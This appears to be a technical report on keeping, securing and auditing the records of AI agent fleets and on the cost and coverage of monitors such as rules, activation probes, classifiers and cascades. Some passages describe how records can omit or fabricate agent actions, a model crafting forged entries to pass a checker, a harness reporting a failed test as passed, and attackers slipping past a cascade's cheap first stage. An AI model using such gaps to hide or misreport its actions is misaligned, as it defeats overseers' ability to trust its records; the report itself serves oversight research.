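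Article 19 requires the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. The 2026 Omnibus amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

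None of these articles requires an operator to keep every token, prompt or intermediate step. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For those systems, it requires logging input data only for searches that produced a match. An operator could satisfy the articles with a well-designed event log, but if an agent makes decisions about people, a log that never records approvals or retrieved documents may not contain enough information to identify risks.

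US credit law puts more weight on content. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Section 1002.12 requires the lender to keep a consumer's application, and other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. If an agent relied on a bank statement, keeping only its hash would not be enough. The rule does not mention tokens, and the lender has no reason under it to store every resent copy of the statement. It is less clear whether the agent's working notes count as information used in the decision, so a cautious lender would keep those too.

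### Privacy against completeness

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids organisations to keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A full record of an agent that reads email contains the words of people who never dealt with the agent and may not know it exists. The possibility that the record will be useful one day is a poor reason to keep all of it for years. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between privacy and auditing but don't establish which privacy measures would leave a record good enough for an audit.

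Redaction removes names, account numbers and other personal details before storage, but deleting them outright can destroy evidence. In the phishing case, the sender's address is personal data that also links the agents' actions. Replacing an address with the same code everywhere it appears preserves the link. The table matching codes to addresses then needs its own encryption key, held by people who do not run the agents. Under the GDPR, the coded records are still personal data for anyone who can reverse the coding.

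A plain hash of a phone number conceals very little, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because an attacker would also need the secret key. Encrypting each customer's content with a separate key makes deletion easier. Once the operator destroys that key, every copy of the customer's text becomes unreadable, including those in backups.

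Keeping content briefly and metadata for much longer is the most useful compromise, because content takes up more space and usually reveals more. This fails when an agent's memory outlasts the stored content. If an agent saves a fact in January and acts on it in June, an auditor needs the January text to judge where the fact came from. Shah and Kathrotia therefore say that the source text must be kept as long as the memory it produced. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a list of when a person wrote to a medical helpdesk may reveal a good deal even without the messages.

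### A retention schedule for the example fleet

Suppose the example fleet uses transfer records and also handles some US consumer credit applications. Under the schedule's assumptions, these applications make up 1% of the new text, monitors or complaints flag another 1%, and a further 1% is the source of saved memories, which expire after six months. The operator keeps separate copies of this material so that it can delete everything in the main store on time.

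| Material | Added per day | Kept for | Total held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and keyed hashes for all transfers | 2.35 GB | 25 months | 1,786 GB |
| Redacted text of all steps | 11.5 GB | 30 days | 346 GB |
| Files and settings for replay | 29.5 GB | 7 days | 207 GB |
| Text from credit applications | 0.115 GB | 25 months after the decision | 88 GB |
| Text from flagged or disputed runs | 0.115 GB | 12 months | 42 GB |
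| Text behind saved memories | 0.115 GB | 6 months | 21 GB |

The total is about 2.5 TB before backups. Keeping the first three rows in full for 25 months would take 33 TB, and a word-for-word log of every request would take 442 TB. Metadata takes up most of the space in this schedule because the operator keeps it 25 times longer than ordinary text.

The 25-month period for metadata is a choice, and outside the credit cases the operator needs a reason under the GDPR to hold records about identifiable people for that long. Keeping metadata for six months would cut the first row to about 430 GB and still meet the AI Act's usual minimum. If the fleet included high-risk systems and the operator's lawyers judged the text to be part of the required logs, the operator would also have to keep the text in the second row for six months. Keeping all the text that long would add about 1.8 TB.

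After an incident, the operator should suspend deletion for the runs involved, and has to do so within seven days to save the files needed for a replay. If a customer complains on day 40 about an email from an unflagged run, the operator no longer has the text. But the customer still has a copy, and its keyed hash will match the one in the record if the text wasn't altered on the way.

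## Storing the record and proving that nothing is missing

The example fleet produces 4.2 TB of new text a year, but logging every request word for word would take 212 TB. The operator also has to convince an outsider that nobody has altered the record and that nothing is missing from it, which is harder than buying the space. These are separate problems, because an unaltered log can still lack an important action.

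### What a year of records costs

The storage prices here are US list prices for Amazon S3, the file-storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). CloudZero, a company that writes about cloud costs, lists the standard tier at $0.023 per GB a month and the cheapest archive, Glacier Deep Archive, at $0.00099. Most of the other rates come from AWS's *Amazon S3* price page. AWS counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, so it bills 4.2 TB as 3,916 GB.

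The table shows the cost of storing a full year of records for twelve months. S3 Tables is a version of S3 that software can query like a database. The last row is for a hosted log service that makes all the text searchable, priced at an assumed $0.50 per GB taken in.

| Charge | Each token stored once (4.2 TB) | Every request word for word (212 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Standard, storage | $1,080 | $54,600 |
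| Glacier Deep Archive, storage | $47 | $2,350 |
| Glacier Deep Archive, one slow retrieval of everything | $10 | $490 |
| S3 Tables, storage | $1,250 | $62,900 |
| S3 Tables, merging and tracking files | $42 | $1,600 |
| Searchable log service, intake and indexing only | $1,960 | $98,900 |

The right-hand column slightly overstates the cost, because AWS charges less per gigabyte beyond the first 50 TB. In plain object storage, most of the bill is for space. In a searchable log service, most of it is probably for intake, since taking in a gigabyte at the assumed price costs as much as keeping it in S3 Standard for almost 22 months. It therefore makes sense to index only the metadata and leave the full text in object storage.

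Storing the text once costs about a dollar per agent per year. Storing the 2.5 TB kept under the previous section's retention schedule would cost about $53 a month. A year of screenshots, at 720 GB a day, would cost about $67,600 to hold, more than the word-for-word log.

The number of files can affect cost more than their size. AWS charges $0.005 per 1,000 write requests in S3 Tables, so saving each of the year's 526 million steps as its own file would cost $2,630, about twice the storage cost. Saving each trajectory as one file would cut this to $26. In the archive, AWS adds 40 KB of metadata to every file and bills 8 KB of that at the standard rate. A step's text is also about 8 KB, so archiving each step separately would cost about $112 a month, compared with $90 in the standard tier. Archiving one file per trajectory would cost about $5 a month.

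### Making the record smaller

Storing repeated text only once saves the most space, reducing storage by a factor of about 50 in the example. The system saves each message or tool result under its hash and describes each request as a list of hashes. Over 100 steps, these lists contain 5,050 hashes and take up 162 KB, a fifth of the size of the trajectory's text. If each request instead points to the previous request and adds only what is new, the lists shrink to a few kilobytes. Because each piece is stored only once, damage to it spoils every request that contained it. Deduplication also works poorly across customers whose text has separate encryption keys, since the same sentence encrypts to different data under each key.

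Compression shrinks the text without losing any of it, but the operator has to compress before encrypting, because encrypted text barely compresses. If compression reduced the text to a third of its size (an assumed figure), the 4.2 TB would become 1.4 TB. It may save surprisingly little on a word-for-word log, because gzip, a common tool, searches only the previous 32 KB for repeats. The average request in the example fleet is 404 KB, so the previous copy of a passage is usually out of range.

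Moving old files to a cheaper tier preserves the information but makes it slower to retrieve. A low-cost retrieval from Deep Archive can take 48 hours. AWS also bills for at least 180 days of storage for every file there, even if the customer deletes it sooner. Even with that minimum, storing text there for only 30 days costs about a quarter of the standard price. The delay is therefore a better reason than the minimum charge to keep recent text in the standard tier, especially if the operator has only seven days to save the files for a replay.

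Pruning discards information permanently. Its methods come from operating-system security, where logs record every file that a program reads or writes. Analysts turn these logs into a provenance graph, which links each action, file and message to those that caused it, and then remove parts that no investigation should need. LogGC (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) deletes events about items such as temporary files once nothing later can depend on them. It made logs 14 times smaller on ordinary users' machines and 37 times smaller on servers, and investigators could still trace attacks accurately. Xu and colleagues (2016) merge repeated events between the same program and file if every path of influence stays unchanged, but the merged log no longer shows the individual events. NodeMerge (Tang and colleagues, 2018) replaces a group of read-only files that a program always loads together with a single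 entry.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider it unclear whether such methods work for networks of agents. The doubt is reasonable because a language model reads its whole context at each step, so any earlier item might have influenced any later action. A 100-step trajectory has 4,950 such pairs of steps, and a rule that deletes only items with no possible later effect would delete almost nothing. Pruning looks more promising for records of activity outside the model, such as the thousands of files that a test script opens and closes. At this fleet's prices, pruning the model's text isn't worth the risk, since standard storage for it would cost only about $32,000 a year even with 30,000 agents.

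### Making changes detectable

Suppose someone at the company wants to hide the log entry in which the threat-intelligence agent approved the phishing sender. A *hash chain* makes this harder because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If they edit the approval, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, and if they delete it, the next entry still contains the hash of the missing one. The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system that seals the records of agent runs.

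To check one entry against a chain, an auditor may have to recompute much of it. A *Merkle tree* makes this faster. The system hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash remains, called the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor hashes these together step by step and checks that the result equals the root.

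Each level halves the number of hashes, so the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. A year's log of 526 million steps needs 29 levels, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million. With one 32-byte hash per level, the proof is 928 bytes. Real proofs can be somewhat larger. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to agents' actions, cites Crosby and Wallach's result of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, uses both kinds of proof.

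An insider who controls the whole log can still change the approval and recompute every later hash and root. The last step is therefore a *signed checkpoint*, in which the operator signs the current root at regular intervals and gives it to someone outside its control. A rewritten log would produce a root that doesn't match the signed one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, similarly notes that only an outside copy of the latest hash in the system's chain can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the entire table.

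*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. A fork means keeping two versions of the log and showing each to a different person.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
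| Delete | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, since no later entry held its hash. The Merkle tree detected them because the system had already computed a root that covered that entry. Without an outside checkpoint, both versions of a forked log pass every test.

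### What tamper evidence costs

One 32-byte hash per step adds 46 MB a day to the example fleet's record, or 0.4% of the size of its text. A year of hashes would cost about $4 to store. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a similar increase, from 476 to 512 bytes per record with the chain and tree together. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with full protection and 6 without the chain. At 48 microseconds per event, the whole fleet would need little more than a minute of processor time a day. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the system had to prepare a signed checkpoint, which can be done in the background.

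Checkpoints can cost more than everything else if the operator publishes them too often. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain, where anyone can read them and the operator can't withdraw them. At their projected fees, 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The example fleet takes 100 steps every six seconds, so a checkpoint every 100 steps would cost about $12,000 a year on the cheaper network and $36 million on Ethereum. One checkpoint an hour would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network, but an intruder could then rewrite up to an hour of history, or 60,000 steps, before the next checkpoint.

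Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor can use a time-stamping service or a shared public log. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust, though the paper includes no test of it against these alternatives.

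An operator can delete personal data without losing tamper evidence. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers only a hash of the content, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases an old message. The system records the erasure in the chain as a separate event. Deleting data by destroying its key takes more care. The flight recorder derives a separate key for each event from one batch key, which lets an auditor read three events out of a thousand and no others. But destroying one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again. If a batch mixes many customers, destroying the batch key to erase one customer's text also erases everyone else's in that batch.

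### An intact record can still be false

A hash shows that a record has not changed since the hash was computed, but not that the record was true at that time. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain over aider's own record and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

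Records also lose content when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model tries to make several at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole message and prompts the model to make just one call. The saved record omits both the message and the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, replies disappeared this way or because of an invalid argument, yet the records looked orderly and complete. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

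Careful reading is an unreliable way to check whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records, the model that best distinguished altered from clean records detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

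*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that stronger signatures can't fix this. The proof compares two possible months. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails. In the second, it sends the same two and a third, unapproved one, which it leaves out of its log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both months, so no rule that reads only this log can tell which month took place or safely conclude that a person approved every email. Refuting that claim is much easier, because it takes only one email that the agent verifiably sent and that a complete list of approvals doesn't cover.

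### How records go missing

The simplest cause of missing records is a crash, because software often holds records in memory and writes them to disk in batches. Saving one file per trajectory, which made storage cheap, could lose up to 100 steps this way. Guda and colleagues require the system to save one record before each tool call starts and another when it finishes. A crash during a call then leaves a start record with no matching finish record. The operator can write these small records to disk immediately and assemble the larger files later.

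Events can also be lost between the agent and the central log, for example when a network is overloaded. If events carry sequence numbers, a lost event shows up as a gap, such as entry 41 followed by entry 43. But the system described by Guda and colleagues assigns a number only when an event reaches the log, so an event that never arrives leaves no gap. Numbering events at the source reveals that loss, except at the end of a run, where the harness must also send a closing entry with the total number of events. Numbering at the source would not have helped with SWE-agent, which never created an entry for the refused replies.

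A complete record can still be misleading if its timestamps come from clocks that are out of sync. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an authorisation server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent logs sending it at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15. If the agent's clock ran four seconds slow, the record would show the email being sent one second before it was approved, and an auditor might report a violation. But the agent's entry also identifies the approval it used, which must have come first. Links like this establish the order even when the clocks are wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues number the events in order and mark those that ran at the same time, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the order of recording for cause and effect.

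Missing records are hardest to notice when an action bypasses the logging. An agent might call a service directly, run a script, or use a software library that nobody connected to the log. Guda and colleagues call this the main way their method fails in practice, because it can certify an incomplete case as complete.

The remedy is to compare the log with a record that someone else writes. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log, with valid signatures, shows three external emails with attachments in March, while the mail gateway shows four. The fourth may be an email the agent sent outside its logged path, an entry the log dropped, or a message from a person using the same account. Settling this would require the gateway to record which program sent each email. It also matters to check for emails that are in the agent's log but not in the gateway's, since they may never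 have gone out.

A model provider's bill is a similar check on model calls. If the bill lists 1,441,000 calls on a day when the fleet logged 1,440,000, 1,000 calls lack a record. A bill that gives only totals doesn't show which ones, and equal errors in opposite directions would cancel out. Network logs can add the time and destination of each connection, though usually not its content.

### Testing a logger outside the agent's reach

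Dai and colleagues built a more thorough version of this comparison. They keep a second log outside the harness, recorded at the two points the harness can't bypass. A relay between the harness and the model saves every request and reply, and the test environment records every program that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares this log with the harness's own record and looks for events that appear in only one of them.

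The most convincing test used 84 runs by three harnesses and fixed all the comparison rules beforehand. The method detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, its search for invented content flagged none, and its search for missing content flagged 15, all correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. In an earlier test on five record formats, the method detected 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exceptions chosen in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, but further exceptions reduced this to one. An operator who adds a new harness should therefore expect some false alarms until the rules fit its format.

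Dai and colleagues also let a model study the rules and try to add false content that would pass. The model failed whenever it wrote new text, but succeeded all 35 times it reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter rule, which lets each outside entry account for only one passage, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

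In a harder case, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so that log also showed a pass. The part of the log that covers the environment contained the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test failed.

The operator could still falsify the outside log, but the model provider's own copies guard against that. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched their log byte for byte. They also confined the runs to a network whose only exit was the relay, and no run managed to connect any other way. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method still needs a test on long runs by many agents.

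Proving that no records are missing takes far more space than proving that none were altered. The outside log needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but took 2.78 times as much in practice because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at each step and the log kept every version. At the lower ratio, the example fleet would store another 12.4 GB a day. This would cost about $1,170 a year, some 270 times as much as the hashes, but still little for a company running 1,000 agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping only the fields that a given check needs, which would also limit the extra copies of personal data. A second log that held only hashes would be much smaller and could show that a message was missing, but not what it said.

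### Does an audit cost more as the log grows?

Guda and colleagues argue that it need not. Once every record carries a case identifier, an index can lead straight to the events of one case. If *E*<sub>case</sub> is the number of events in the case and *E*<sub>total</sub> the number in the whole log, the time to reconstruct a decision is

*T* = O(*E*<sub>case</sub>)

and not O(*E*<sub>total</sub>). The log grows every day, but a finished case doesn't, so an audit next year should take about as long as one today. In the example fleet, a case of 300 steps contains about 2.4 MB of text. Without an index, an auditor might have to search all 4.2 TB.

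This result is derived, and Guda and colleagues did not measure it. Index lookups take very slightly longer as the log grows. At an assumed 40 bytes a step, the index would also add 21 GB a year, which would cost about $5. The software changes cost more, because existing tools had no place for a case identifier and the company had to change every tool's interface and test each one again.

The argument assumes that everything relevant carries the right identifier. An agent that answers 20 customers in one step would need 20 identifiers on that step. Causes can also lie outside the case. If an agent acts on a memory that it saved while working for someone else, or on a post that 999 other agents could read, the auditor has to follow links into other cases, and the cost of the audit depends on how far those links lead.

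A case lookup can't show that nothing is missing, because it returns only the events filed under that case. The proof by Guda and colleagues assumes that no events are misfiled or unrecorded. To find such events, the operator has to compare the full log for the period with the gateway's and the provider's records, which for the example fleet means matching about 43 million steps a month. That work grows with the fleet, but software can do it once a day for all cases together instead of repeating it for each audit.

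## Choosing monitors by what they cost and catch

Having a large language model read the example fleet's text would cost far more than storing it. Storing a year of text for twelve months costs about $1,080. Reading it once, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, would cost about $2,880 per day of text, or just over $1 million for the year.

An operator can choose between large models that read whole trajectories and cheaper monitors such as fixed rules, probes on a model's internal activations, and small trained classifiers. Many operators will want more than one type, because each examines different evidence and so misses different problems.

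### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests each step against a condition written in advance, such as "block any payment above $10,000" or "flag any change to the approved-sender list". Software compares the tool's name and arguments with the condition without a language model, so the cost is close to zero. Aegis took a few milliseconds to check and record a call. An operator can also read a rule and know exactly when it will fire, which isn't true of the other kinds of monitor.

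Rules miss harm that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A limit of $10,000 per payment won't catch two payments of $6,000. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly say that restricting what agents can do works for predicted failures, and that monitoring is for the rest. A rule also fails if the record doesn't show the information it checks, as with the numbered browser clicks in the tests by Zhang, Yang and Xu. Those tests paired rules with an auditing model, so they don't show how well rules work alone.

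### Probes on a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a very small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a score:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that harmful text scores high.

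Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with about 8 billion operations per token for a separate model of 4 billion parameters, about 21,000 times as many.

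McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the tests used six other sets of conversations, most of them written by people. The probes separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the compute.

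The results were weaker when the threshold was strict enough to flag only 1% of low-stakes cases. The best probe then caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither catches enough to be the only monitor, but a probe can work as a first filter if a false alarm only triggers a second check. A probe like this also detects high stakes rather than harm, so it may flag a correct answer about a drug dose as readily as a wrong one.

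Google has put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with prompted language models at detecting user requests for help with cyberattacks. Its error score gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. The selected probe scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% or so to a language model gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

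The main obstacle for most operators is getting access to the model's activations, which a probe needs. A company that rents a model through an ordinary API receives only text, so it would have to rely on the provider's probes or run a model on its own hardware. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, so an operator who changes the agents' model has to train and test a new probe.

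### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a separate language model, usually much smaller than the agent's, that has learned from labelled examples to score text for harm. It doesn't need access to the agent's activations, but it has to process the text again.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case. Anthropic wrote rules about which content to allow, had a model generate examples from those rules, and trained classifiers on the examples. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations.

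Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then tested four designs. Testers tried to get past each one with jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The table shows how much computing each design uses, with the older design set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
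| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| A small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| A probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

Reading the prompt and answer together helped because some answers look harmless without the question. The last column is based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures, so the ranking of the last three designs is uncertain. The fall in cost is much clearer. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

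The 1% figure assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper agent. These classifiers are built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wouldn't flag an agent deleting a company's backups, and an operator who wanted to catch that would need different training examples.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested an option between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained only the last layer of the main model and reused the computation from all the other layers. This method used an estimated 4% as much compute as the main model and detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25%. Their best simple probes used about 0.1% and did about as well as a classifier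 that used 2%. The 4% and 0.1% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

### AgentForesight, a small auditor for agent runs

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier, AgentForesight-7B, for a job closer to monitoring a fleet. After each step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. It looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed.

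They collected 2,272 runs by groups of agents that solved maths problems, wrote code or searched for answers. They kept 332 of these for testing, 169 sound and 163 failed. They compared their auditor with general models that had no special training for the task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came closest to matching it.

| Measure | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Time per call | 1.03 s on one H200 GPU | 25.77 s |
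| Charge per 1,000 calls | None | $2.97 |
| Sound runs with a false alarm | 2.37% | 43.20% |
| Failed runs with the right step named | 59.51% | 53.99% |
| Exact-F1 | 66.44 | 46.56 |

Exact-F1 combines the share of failed runs in which a model identified the right step with the share of its alarms that identified the right step. The paper's written definition leaves out false alarms on sound runs, but the reported scores only work out if those alarms are included. These scores imply that AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm in 125 of the 163 failed runs (77%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 142 (87%). However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, also raised false alarms in almost half of the sound runs.

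AgentForesight-7B also had an advantage because it was trained on runs from the same collection as the test. In the coding and maths groups, where researchers had planted errors in all the failed coding runs and most of the failed maths runs, its Exact-F1 was 27 to 30 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. In the third group, where most failures had arisen naturally, its lead was only seven points. AgentForesight-7B may partly have learned what planted errors look like.

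A separate benchmark of failed runs gives some support. AgentForesight-7B identified the right step in 57.69% of cases, against 38.10% for GPT-4.1. But these percentages can't come from the same number of runs, so each probably excludes the runs in which that model raised no alarm.

Running the auditor locally avoids a charge per call, but the hardware still costs money. The example fleet takes 1.44 million steps a day, and at 1.03 seconds each, checking them all would require about 17 H200s running continuously. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per GPU, that is about $1,240 a day, or $0.86 per 1,000 calls. On a smaller GPU, the RTX 4500 Ada, a call took 4.73 seconds, so the fleet would need 79 of them. Processing many calls together should reduce the number of GPUs needed in both cases.

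The fleet's runs are also much longer than the test runs, which averaged 11.5 turns. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues limited training prompts to 8,192 tokens, and a trajectory in the example fleet passes that length at its fifth step. They trained the auditor on honest mistakes, such as a wrong town name from a search, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would catch an agent sabotaging its task.

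### Large models and the reading bill

A large general model can read a whole trajectory and answer a question about it in plain language. It can connect a web page in step 3 with a payment in step 90, which a rule applied to single steps cannot do. The operator can look for a different kind of harm by changing the instructions instead of training a new classifier. The drawback is how much text the model has to read.

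Suppose the monitor's provider charges $1 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens, and $5 per million output tokens. For the example fleet, the monitor takes in 2.88 billion tokens a day if it reads everything once, and 145.4 billion if it rereads the whole trajectory after every step.

| How the monitor reads | Cost per day | Share of the agents' own bill |
|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory once, when it ends | $2,880 | 14% |
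| Whole trajectory every ten steps, with caching | $4,180 | 20% |
| Whole trajectory at every step, with caching | $17,100 | 83% |
| Whole trajectory at every step, without caching | $145,000 | 700% |

With caching, monitoring every step costs $2,880 a day for new text and $14,256 for 142.6 billion cached tokens. Running the agents costs the same two amounts plus the cost of their output. If we also assume that agents write 500 of the 2,000 new tokens in each step, their output costs $3,600 and the total for running them is about $20,700 a day.

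These amounts don't include the monitor's output. One 300-token verdict per trajectory would cost $22 a day, but one at every step would cost $2,160, three-quarters as much as a full reading. A monitor that reasons at length before each verdict could cost several times that.

At these prices, rereading everything with a cache costs less than rereading a tenth of it without one. Reading only the last ten steps each time would cost about $27,000 a day, because a cache normally matches text from the beginning of a request, and a moving window has a new beginning at almost every step.

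Audit prices vary widely by model. At the providers' official prices in May 2026, 1,000 audit calls in the AgentForesight tests cost $0.24 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $0.92 with Gemini-3-Flash, $1.83 with Claude-Haiku-4.5 and $3.69 with GPT-4.1. At those rates, auditing the example fleet's 1.44 million daily steps would cost between $344 and $5,310 a day. But the test calls were short, while the fleet's average call would contain 101,000 tokens. At the assumed prices, 1,000 calls of that length would cost $11.90 with caching and $101 without.

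The next table compares all four kinds of monitor on the same scale. The agents themselves cost $0.0144 a step. The table estimates the added cost of the other monitors from the overheads in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, which are 0.1% of that amount for the probe and 2–25% for the classifiers. These estimates assume that price is proportional to the amount of computation.

| Monitor | Cost per step | Time for a result | Main blind spot |
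|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Milliseconds | Harm that nobody foresaw |
| Probe | $0.00001 | Almost none beyond the model's own | Text unlike its training examples |
| Small trained classifier | $0.0003 to $0.0036 | About a second | Harm it wasn't trained to find, and long runs |
| Large model, one reading at the end | $0.0020 | After the run is over | Mistakes that the agent and the monitor share |
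| Large model, cached reading at every step | $0.0119 | Up to half a minute | The same |

The times come from different tests on different hardware, and they matter most when an agent has to wait for the verdict.

### What a cascade costs and catches

A *cascade* uses a cheap monitor on everything and a dearer one on suspicious cases. If the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per trajectory, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first passes on a share *f*, then a share 1 − *f* costs only *c*<sub>1</sub> and the rest costs *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>. The average cost is

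(1 − *f*)*c*<sub>1</sub> + *f*(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>) = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *f* · *c*<sub>2</sub>

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula and measure *f* on harmless cases only, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the cost.

Reading a 200,000-token trajectory in full costs $0.20 at the assumed prices. If a first stage costs $0.002 per trajectory and sends 5% of trajectories on for a full reading, the average cost per trajectory is $0.002 + 0.05 × $0.20 = $0.012. This would cut the cost of monitoring the example fleet from $2,880 a day to $173, which is less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

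Anthropic's results fit the formula well. In the two-classifier design, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c*<sub>2</sub> set at 1, the cost is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report, so a larger second-stage model would have added little to the cost, while a cheaper first stage could save a lot. The team replaced the first classifier with a probe that cost almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives a cost of 0.055 for this design, which is 7.9 times lower, and they report a reduction of about eight times.

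The cascade can miss harmful trajectories at either stage, so its overall recall is lower than that of each stage. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful trajectories to the second, and the second flags 90% of those it receives, recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful trajectories, the first stage wrongly clears 50, the second wrongly clears another 95, and 855 are flagged. Even a perfect second stage would only raise recall to 95%, because it cannot flag trajectories that the first stage has already cleared.

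The operator can raise that ceiling only by improving the first stage or lowering its threshold. Passing on 10% instead of 5% would raise the average cost from $0.012 to $0.022. If this lifted the first stage's recall to 98%, the cascade's would rise to 88.2%. An attacker who gets past the cheap monitor never faces the expensive one, so a cascade that does well on a fixed set of examples still needs testing against people who are trying to beat it.

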